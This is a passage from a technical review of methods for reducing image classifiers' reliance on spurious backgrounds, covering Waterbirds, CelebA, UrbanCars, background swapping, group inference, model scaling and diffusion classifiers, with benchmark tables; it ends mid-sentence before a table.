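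They also derived how many errors should come from minority groups. If a network's prediction follows the background in all but a share $\epsilon$ of images, the minority share of its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$ this gives 72%. The 46% in JTT's error set is lower because a real network doesn't follow the background equally in every group. JTT's identification network misclassified 88% of waterbirds on land but only 37% of landbirds on water.

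ProME, by Wang and colleagues, infers groups from the network it is training rather than from a separate one. After five passes of ERM, it measures how much closer each image's features are to the centre of its own class than to the centre of the other. It splits the training images at the median of this margin and continues training with penalties on differences between the two halves. It saves several versions of the network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-labelled validation images, and keeps the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

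Wang and colleagues report that minority images make up 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the high-margin half. These figures cannot describe the training set, because its 240 minority images would fill at most 10% of either half. Most of the training images in the low-margin half must therefore come from majority groups.

ProME reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but its control experiments suggest that the inferred groups contribute little to that score. Before the last layer was refitted, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% without the penalties between the halves and 78.9% with them. After refitting, the two were nearly equal (90.7% and 90.3%). With ordinary ERM features, DFR does about as well as ProME.

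The results for neural classification trees and ProME come from preprints. JTT and EIIL both appeared in 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is peer-reviewed.

### How much do these methods need labelled validation images?

JTT uses no group labels to train, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a group label for every validation image. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy collapsed:

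| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Tuning JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy halved its worst-group accuracy on CelebA, to below the 47.2% that ERM reached when tuned with group labels. Tuning this way tended to select weaker weight penalties and longer training. Both let a network fit more of the training images, which leaves JTT fewer misclassified images to upweight.

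Fairly few group labels may be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. CelebA is a more realistic test because its validation set, unlike that of Waterbirds, is not balanced. With a twentieth of the CelebA set (993 images, perhaps nine of them showing blond men), JTT reached 82.2%, no worse than with the full set.

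The labels themselves are therefore a modest cost, although, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone still has to know which cue to label.

Some newer methods avoid group labels. XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and infers groups from the confident errors each network makes on the half it was not trained on. Garg and colleagues treat the branches they infer as groups, and choose the settings that give the highest validation accuracy on the worst branch. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in the preprint *SAGE*, cluster the training images by their features, train an image generator to imitate each cluster, and produce extra images of the rare kinds. They also generate a balanced set for refitting the last layer, so they need no balanced real images.

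| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Choosing settings | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Choosing settings | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SSA | Training and choosing settings | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| ProME | Training and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
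| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |

The scores come from different papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But three methods that use no group labels at all score above JTT on both datasets, which suggests that the labels are not necessary. The CelebA scores are better evidence for this because the Waterbirds validation images are balanced, which can help even a method that ignores their group labels.

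### When does inferring the groups fail?

If the identification network fits every training image, JTT's error set is empty and its final run is ordinary ERM. This would happen after the standard 300-pass run on Waterbirds. Stopping too early is also harmful, since the network then makes many errors that have little to do with the background. Liu and colleagues varied the identification run from 20 to 100 passes and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and fell on either side. XRM protects against memorising more directly by using held-out images, which the network can't have memorised.

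JTT also upweights images with wrong labels. A network that relies on the background predicts "landbird" both for a real waterbird on land and for a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". JTT counts both predictions as errors and gives both images 100 times the normal weight. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random, about 35 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with 49 correctly flagged waterbirds on land. At 5% there would be about 175, and the extra weight would mostly train the network to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

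The known labelling errors in Waterbirds probably harm JTT less than random errors would. The dataset's makers assigned backgrounds according to the labels, so most landbirds mislabelled "waterbird" are on water. A network that relies on the background predicts the false label for these images, so JTT doesn't flag them as errors.

Errors also reveal little when the background is no easier to learn than the bird. Garg and colleagues say their trees fail in this case, and for the same reason, the distance rule of Li and colleagues works only if the spurious feature is strong enough.

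None of these methods can recover minority groups that are missing from the training images. With $\rho = 1$, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives a minority share of zero among the errors. Zhang and colleagues assume at least one training image from every group, and Li and colleagues skip any class in which no image lies nearer to another class's centre than to its own. If the 240 minority images were removed from the Waterbirds training set, a network's remaining errors would be on blurred, unusual or mislabelled birds against the expected background. Neither upweighting those images nor adding group labels would weaken the link between bird and background, because every waterbird would still be on water.

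## Can the background cue be removed by changing the images?

Editing the images can break the link between bird and background. For example, a program can cut a waterbird out of a lake scene and paste it into a forest, but this requires identifying which pixels belong to the bird. Some methods get this information from people or existing annotations, while others are meant to weaken the background cue without locating the bird.

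### Training on random backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues used pasted versions of ImageNet-9 for training as well as testing. They trained one ResNet-50 on about 45,000 original photographs and others on pasted sets of the same size. The pasted sets included Mixed-Rand (random backgrounds), Mixed-Same, and Mixed-Next, in which the background always comes from the next class in a fixed order.

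| Training images | Tested on original photographs | Tested on Mixed-Same | Tested on Mixed-Rand | Tested on backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 8.2% |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or about 18 according to its full results, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points.

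Most of that drop in accuracy seems to come from the pasting. The Mixed-Same network also trained on pasted objects, but with backgrounds that fit, and it was 10.9 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network trained on ordinary photographs. Rough cut-outs probably contributed, since Xiao and colleagues removed very bad ones by hand only from the test images. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy by another 1.8 points. It also accounts for the whole gain on Mixed-Rand, because Mixed-Same training did not improve accuracy there.

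Better cut-outs might therefore avoid much of the loss. Including some ordinary photographs in the training set might also avoid much of it, as this helped when Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a last layer on Mixed-Rand.

Replacing the backgrounds removes the cue only if the new ones are assigned at random. The Mixed-Next network, trained on images that paired each class with another class's backgrounds, reached 78.1% accuracy on new images with the same pairing but only 52.3% on ordinary photographs. On backgrounds alone it scored below the 11.1% expected from guessing, so it had learned the new pairing as a cue.

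### Automated background swapping

Xiao and colleagues relied on ImageNet's boxes around objects, which many datasets lack. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, from June 2026, describes a method called AutoBackSwap that needs rough outlines for only a few hundred images. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. A person marks the bird in 287 training images on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
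2. A second network, the detector, learns from these images to label each patch as bird or background, and then labels the whole training set.
3. A program cuts out each bird with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. To extract the background, it uses a different threshold and removes every patch that might contain part of the bird.
4. A pretrained image generator, AOT-GAN, fills the hole. If parts of the bird remained, it might draw a bird there again.
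5. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each bird at random and pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The classifier trains on these composites by ordinary ERM.

The program picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then takes a background from that class. Since 95% of the birds in each class have a matching background, land and water each appear about half the time, and no background labels are needed. The result resembles the 50% training set of Kirichenko and colleagues, on which ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%.

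The researchers compared AutoBackSwap with seven other ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50, first on the full training set and then without the 240 minority images. Each figure is an average over five runs:

| Method | Worst group, full training set | Worst group, no minority images | Plain test average, no minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
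| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 78.6% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Heavy augmentation blends images, pastes patches of one into another and changes their colours. CORAL penalises statistical differences between the features of images with different backgrounds. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's 2021 method edits images to train the network to recognise an object on an altered background and to lower its confidence when the object is missing. Here it used exact outlines of every training bird.

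When minority images are available, AutoBackSwap has no clear lead over the best reweighting methods. It beats DFR by 2.3 points in the table, but Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 92.9% for DFR. Group DRO's 82.2% is also well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached after tuning.

AutoBackSwap far outperforms reweighting when the training set has no minority images, meaning no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background can then fit every training image, so reweighting those images does not push the network to use the bird instead. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations, which a background-only classifier would get wrong.

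DFR presumably fell to 15.1% because it lacked suitable images for refitting the last layer, not because the network lacked bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without minority images and still got 89.9% after refitting its last layer on all four groups. Refitting is therefore a good alternative to editing the images for anyone who can collect even a few dozen real minority images.

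The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Without minority images, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8%, compared with 45.5% for Chang and colleagues' method and 21.4% for ERM. The researchers did not retune the settings, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

They also tested general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. SAM 3, which outlines named objects, reached 38.0%, and the language-and-vision model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background. The scores for CLIP and SAM 3 are poor evidence that these models rely on the background. Their plain average accuracies were 60.0% and 64.1%, below the 77.8% from always answering "landbird", so they may not sort species into landbirds and waterbirds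 as the dataset does.

### Dogs, vehicles and rough outlines

Two other tests used AI-generated images. Spawrious contains four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert and snow. In its one-to-one versions, most training images of each breed show that breed's own background, but a tenth show a background that all the breeds share. In the many-to-many versions, pairs of breeds share two backgrounds, and the pairs exchange backgrounds at test time. Spurious Vehicles uses the many-to-many design with four types of vehicle.

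| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Chang and colleagues' method, worst group | AutoBackSwap, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
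| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Vehicles | 9.5% | 4.8% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

AutoBackSwap did about as well as ERM on the easiest dog test, where there was little to correct. In the many-to-many tests, where training images contain no exceptions, Group DRO did worse than ERM and both editing methods did much better. Most differences between the two editing methods are small, but Chang and colleagues' method needs an outline of every object, whereas AutoBackSwap's detector learned from 400 coarse outlines. CLIP's worst-group accuracies on the dog tests were between 79.6% and 92.4%, far higher than on Waterbirds.

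None of these datasets consists of ordinary photographs. The Waterbirds test images are composites, so they cannot be used to detect the kind of accuracy loss that pasting caused on ImageNet-9. The dog and vehicle pictures are not composites, and AutoBackSwap's high accuracy on them is some evidence against a large loss of that kind.

The outlines can be rough, but they have to include the whole object. On Waterbirds without minority images, labelling a patch as bird if it contained even one bird pixel hardly reduced worst-group accuracy. Labelling only patches that lay entirely inside the bird reduced it sharply, probably because this leaves parts of the bird in the background. Worst-group accuracy was also much lower with grids of 8 by 8 patches or coarser.

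The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered less. Filling the hole with the average colour of the rest of the scene scored only about 2 points lower than using AOT-GAN. Drawing backgrounds from all the training images, about three-quarters of which show land, gave 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for an even split between land and water. Making the background independent of the bird evidently matters more than having equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

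### MaskTune

MaskTune, by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, needs no outlines. It first trains a network by ERM and makes a heatmap for each training image, in which $A_{ij}$ estimates how much pixel $j$ of image $i$ contributed to the prediction. It then blacks out the pixels for which

$$A_{ij} > \mu_i + 2\sigma_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's heatmap. Finally, it trains the same network for one more pass on the masked images, with a low learning rate so that the network does not forget what it learned before.

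If the network classified a gull by the water around it, MaskTune's mask should cover some of that water and leave the gull as the best remaining evidence. The method assumes nothing about where the object is. It hides whatever the network used most, even if that was the gull's beak, and so assumes that the network can classify the image without it.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested this on their corrected version of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% with ERM to 86.4%, while average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. Group DRO reached 89.3%. These scores can't be compared with scores on the standard dataset, which still contains the wrong labels.

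On ImageNet-9, MaskTune scored 91.1% on Mixed-Same and 78.6% on Mixed-Rand, a background gap of 12.5 points. The baseline, taken from Xiao and colleagues, had a gap of 14.2 points. This comparison is weak evidence that masking narrows the gap, because MaskTune started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and pretrained networks already have smaller gaps.

MaskTune works best when the cue is compact. On handwritten digits with a small blue square in one corner, it did much better than masking a random part of each image. A forest background fills most of an image, so masking the most influential part may leave plenty of trees visible. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that masking may not work when the cue is a slight change to every pixel, such as a tint from a particular camera.

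### SAGE

SAGE, a method from Luo and colleagues, generates new images for rare clusters of training images without using any information about where the object is. It clusters the images in each class by their CLIP features and gives each cluster its own made-up word. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, on captions that combine the class name with the cluster's word.

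After merging clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing, SAGE favours the rare ones. If merged cluster $G$ contains $N_G$ training images, its share of the generated images is

$$\frac{1/N_G}{\sum_{G'} 1/N_{G'}}.$$

So a cluster of 25 waterbirds on land gets ten times as many new images as a cluster of 250 waterbirds on water. SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains and trains a ResNet-50 by ERM on the original and generated images. It then refits the last layer on another generated set that has an equal number of images from every merged cluster.

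This works only if images with unusual backgrounds form their own clusters. In a check on the Waterbirds training and validation images, 93.7% had the most common background in their cluster. Putting each class into a single cluster would give 86.0%, so clustering separated out only about half of the images with unusual backgrounds.

Most of SAGE's gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 73.2% to 89.5%, comes from refitting the last layer. Adding the generated images to the training set without refitting raised accuracy only to 77.5%. Adding images generated from the class name alone lowered it to 70.5%, so generating more images does not help unless they cover the rare groups. Refitting the last layer of a network trained only on the original images gave 84.1% to 88.6%, depending on the size of the generated set. Luo and colleagues got 89.7% using the same simplified refitting procedure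 with real, group-balanced images.

Locating the object may still help. Luo and colleagues list 93.0% for Diffusion Driven Balancing, a 2025 method that uses a segmentation model to find objects before generating images. It also uses group information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of segmentation.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

These Waterbirds results all come from a dataset with one deliberate spurious feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when there are two. In its dataset, UrbanCars, the classifier has to decide whether a car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The spurious features are the scene behind the car, such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

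In training, the scene matches the car in 95% of images and so does the second object, independently of each other. Both match in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of images, only the scene is mismatched in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy on each mismatched kind fell below the average, weighted by the training proportions:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Drop, scene mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
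|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, scene labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |

Group DRO with scene labels reduced reliance on the scene but more than doubled the drop for mismatched objects. With object labels, the reverse happened. This is probably because a network that can no longer lower its loss with one cue gets a stronger training signal from the other, which still matches the car in 95% of images. Group DRO did reduce the drop with both cues mismatched, but it moved part of the problem to images that ERM had handled fairly well.

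Methods that infer groups have the same difficulty. After one pass through the data, the ERM network's answers matched the scene in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore reduced reliance on the scene when its first network was trained for one pass, and on the second object when it was trained for two. In both cases, reliance on the other cue increased.

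The evidence that editing backgrounds causes this problem is weaker. On UrbanCars, Chang and colleagues' method eliminated the accuracy drop for mismatched objects, while the drop for mismatched scenes grew by only 0.7 points. In ImageNet, many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues stamped a similar watermark on every test image, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often predicted "carton".

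Li and colleagues then refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 using images with altered backgrounds. The background gap shrank from 5.2 to 4.7 points. The watermark raised accuracy on real cartons by 30 points before the refit and 36 points afterwards, which they count as greater reliance on the watermark. However, the test had 50 carton images, so the 6-point difference is only three images. The overall loss from the watermark shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

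AutoBackSwap might remove both cues in UrbanCars, because a detector trained to find only the car would treat the hydrant or cow as background, but nobody appears to have tried this in these experiments. It would not remove a cue on the object itself, such as a watermark across a carton, a limitation its creators warn about.

Last Layer Ensemble is the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. It alters the training images in a separate way for each known cue and trains one last layer on each kind of altered image, plus one on the unaltered images. All of them share a feature extractor. Another small classifier estimates the probability $P(d \mid x)$ that image $x$ resembles alteration $d$, and the final class scores are

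$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x),$$

where $z_d$ are the scores from the last layer for that alteration. Separate layers avoid forcing one layer to learn from alterations that conflict. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the method reduced all three drops. On ImageNet, it cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A single last layer trained on all the alterations reduced the watermark loss almost as much, to 6.7 points, but left the background gap at 5.1.

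These tests favour the method because its training alterations closely resemble the changes in the test images. The method also requires someone to list the cues in advance and design an alteration for each. Li and colleagues accept this limit, citing a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about them.

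## Do larger models and broader pretraining close the gap?

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet is small by current standards, so its reliance on backgrounds might come from its size or limited pretraining. Larger networks and broader pretraining raise worst-group accuracy in some settings, but neither does so reliably. The evidence differs among larger networks fine-tuned by ERM on the same imbalanced images, vision-language models used without fine-tuning, and vision-language models trained further.

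### Larger networks fine-tuned by ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks of several sizes by ERM until they fitted almost every training image. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size made almost no difference. Size also made no difference when the networks started from random weights, which suggests that the gain on Waterbirds depends on what a larger network learns from ImageNet.

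In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with size only if they also balanced the classes suitably. On unbalanced data it stayed level or fell. When they repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes, size helped much more on Waterbirds than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend.

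These results partly explain the disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues, who found in 2020 that larger models did worse. Their experiments reweighted the groups and did not fine-tune a pretrained network. A larger version of a pretrained network is a reasonable choice when the whole network is fine-tuned, but it doesn't replace balancing the data or retraining the last layer.

### 194 vision-language models without fine-tuning

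Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images on the web, contain an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$ that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. To classify an image $x$ without further training, called zero-shot classification, one writes a caption $t_c$ for each class and picks the closest match:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

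A zero-shot model never trains on the test dataset's imbalanced images, so if it relies on the background, it learned to do so from its web pretraining data.

In July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos reported zero-shot tests of 194 public models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and covered 16 families and 24 training datasets. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a second object can mislead the classifier.

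The rank correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Larger models often have better training data too, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder. Some of these series, in order of increasing size, were:

| Model family and training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
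|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.2%, 77.9%, 77.5%, 80.1% | 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9%, 87.6% | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B (224-pixel images) | 79.6%, 81.5%, 82.7% | 87.1%, 84.1%, 85.6% | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B (256-pixel images) | 79.3%, 82.3%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 85.5%, 85.9% | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B (378-pixel images) | 82.3%, 83.0% | 84.4%, 86.0% | 76.8%, 31.2% |

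The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 such comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but these figures support only the weaker claim that size has no dependable effect there. The 26 changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so their average would have a standard error of almost 5 points even if they were independent. They aren't, because the same models appear in several comparisons. The average fall also comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, which lost 14.9 points on average over nine comparisons. The other 17 comparisons show an average gain of 1.5 points.

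### Why the average can rise without the worst group

In everyday photographs the context usually fits the object, so a model that gets better at using both will become more accurate on average. In the UrbanCars training set, for example, the background and the co-occurring object both fit the car in 90.25% of images, and neither does in 0.25%. If a larger model gains 3 points of accuracy on the first group and loses 20 on the second, with no other change, its average accuracy on images in these proportions still rises by about 2.7 points.

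Sarridis and colleagues checked which UrbanCars images larger models classify better:

| Cues that contradict the car | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They interpret the first column as a sign that larger models exploit context better. That interpretation fits the rows with a misleading object, but not the row with only a misleading background, where the correlation is almost as high as when nothing is misleading. The study's results for backgrounds alone are therefore more encouraging than its overall result.

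Worst-group accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to context. Nobody adjusts a zero-shot model's balance between the two classes, so if its captions for urban cars match every photograph slightly too well, all the country-car groups lose accuracy, even if the model relies on context no more than before. This might explain part of the 48-point fall between the two smaller SigLIP2 models in the table. Caption wording does affect the results, since a different set of captions raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19.

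### Training data and patch size

The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. The effect of data quality is less clear. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to curation alone, but the averages cover different models, and DFNDR-2B also uses dataset reinforcement. DFN-2B, which is filtered similarly but not reinforced, averaged only 62.8%. DataComp-1B and its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0%, although models trained on the filtered version were much more accurate on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%).

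Vision transformers divide an image into square patches, and smaller patches preserve more detail. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average; accuracy fell in six of the seven. On CelebA, the same increase raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

### CLIP and transformers on Waterbirds

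Zero-shot results for CLIP on Waterbirds vary too much for a single figure to be informative. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP, while the background-swapping study reports 31.5% for a CLIP model. Differences in model version and captions could account for much of the disparity. The 2022 test is better evidence of background reliance because it reports accuracy for all four groups. CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds fell from 88.3% on water backgrounds to 70.1% on land backgrounds, and its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

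Further training helps, but the method matters. *StarFT* (2025) reports a gap of 61.2 points between average and worst-group accuracy for a zero-shot model on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning on ImageNet with an extra loss against spurious features narrowed it to 49.9 points, without any training on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead applied automatic feature reweighting (AFR) to a CLIP model on Waterbirds itself and reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy over five runs. Earlier results for other networks provide a comparison:

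| Network | Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, background-swapping study | None | 31.5% |
| CLIP, *Perceptual Grouping* | None | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ERM, no minority images | 33.4% |
| Vision transformer | ERM, no minority images | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | AFR | 90.4% |
| CLIP with a ConvNeXt image encoder | AFR | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% |
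| ConvNeXt Large | Deep feature reweighting | 97.2% |

A vision transformer was no protection against training images without exceptions, and the CLIP model had no advantage over ResNet-50 under AFR.

ConvNeXt Large's pretraining images included many of the Waterbirds bird types, so its lead over ResNet-50 after last-layer retraining may not come from size alone. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes both Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 as relatively close to the pretraining data of the networks it uses, such as CLIP and DINOv2. A network pretrained on images of a species against many backgrounds has less to learn from the imbalanced training set. Comparisons between CLIP and an ImageNet network have the same problem because their pretraining images differ. The comparison of ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 is cleaner because both were pretrained on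 ImageNet, but it still measures the combined effect of size and pretraining.

### Does web data bring its own background correlations?

Broader pretraining may give a model better features for recognising objects, making it depend less on context. *From What to How* (2025) supports this view. It tested how well CLIP models separate real examples of a class from images that resemble the class only through a spurious cue. Larger models did better, and CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers, though much worse with ambiguous words and text inside images.

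The opposing view is that web photographs also show animals mostly in their usual habitats, so training on more of them can reinforce the association between animal and background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that CLIP looks robust on existing tests because those tests target the shortcuts of ImageNet models. Their own test, CounterAnimal, compares animals in common and unusual backgrounds. They found that the backgrounds in this test affected CLIP models with various encoders and training data but had limited influence on ImageNet models, though larger models and better data still helped.

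CounterAnimal probably overstates CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), the dataset divides images into easy and hard sets using CLIP's own accuracy, which would make CLIP look worse than other models even if backgrounds had no effect. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that the accuracy gap between the sets remained when the backgrounds were replaced with grey and the images were cropped to the animal, so the photographs must differ in other ways, such as pose.

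Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of background. To find the cause of each error, they hid parts of the image from the model and checked which parts most affected its prediction. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose from 59.7% for a large encoder to 61.6% for the largest, while the share of errors due to the background rose from 16.9% to 17.8%. The background therefore caused errors on about 6.8% of all images for both models. Confusion between similar classes caused many more errors.

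A narrower test in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) suggests that pretraining data can matter as much as architecture. Adding noise to a background feature in photographs of loggerhead turtles lowered accuracy by 73.8 points for ResNet-50, 30.8 points for a standard vision transformer, and 53.8 points for a CLIP model with the same type of transformer. These figures cover only one class, and some networks may simply tolerate noise better.

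The two views are compatible because better features can raise accuracy on misleading backgrounds while the model continues to use the background. In the ImageNet-OOC1k tests, all 35 pretrained models lost accuracy as the mismatch grew.

### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and is normally used to generate pictures. It can also classify an image by adding noise $\epsilon$ and finding the label that helps it predict that noise best:

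$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise level $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. This might avoid gradient starvation, because a diffusion model has to account for the whole image, including the bird.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using networks trained from scratch so that differences in pretraining data could not explain the result. They chose all settings without group labels. On Waterbirds, the diffusion classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy and 96.8% average accuracy, compared with 32.2% and 88.8% for ERM. Just Train Twice reached only 32.9% on the worst group. On CelebA, the diffusion classifier's worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, barely better than the 68.9% from a class-balanced ordinary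 classifier.

The diffusion network had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference on Waterbirds, because ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50. In a text experiment with networks of equal size, the generative method also raised worst-group accuracy, from 35.7% to 61.4%, but lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

The generative classifier doesn't always help. In simulations with simple linear models, it ignored the spurious feature when the core feature was very consistent within each class, but it had lower average and worst-group accuracy than the ordinary classifier when the core feature varied more.

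Pretrained diffusion models can depend heavily on backgrounds. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a CLIP model that uses the same text encoder. They tested both without fine-tuning on 20 ImageNet classes:

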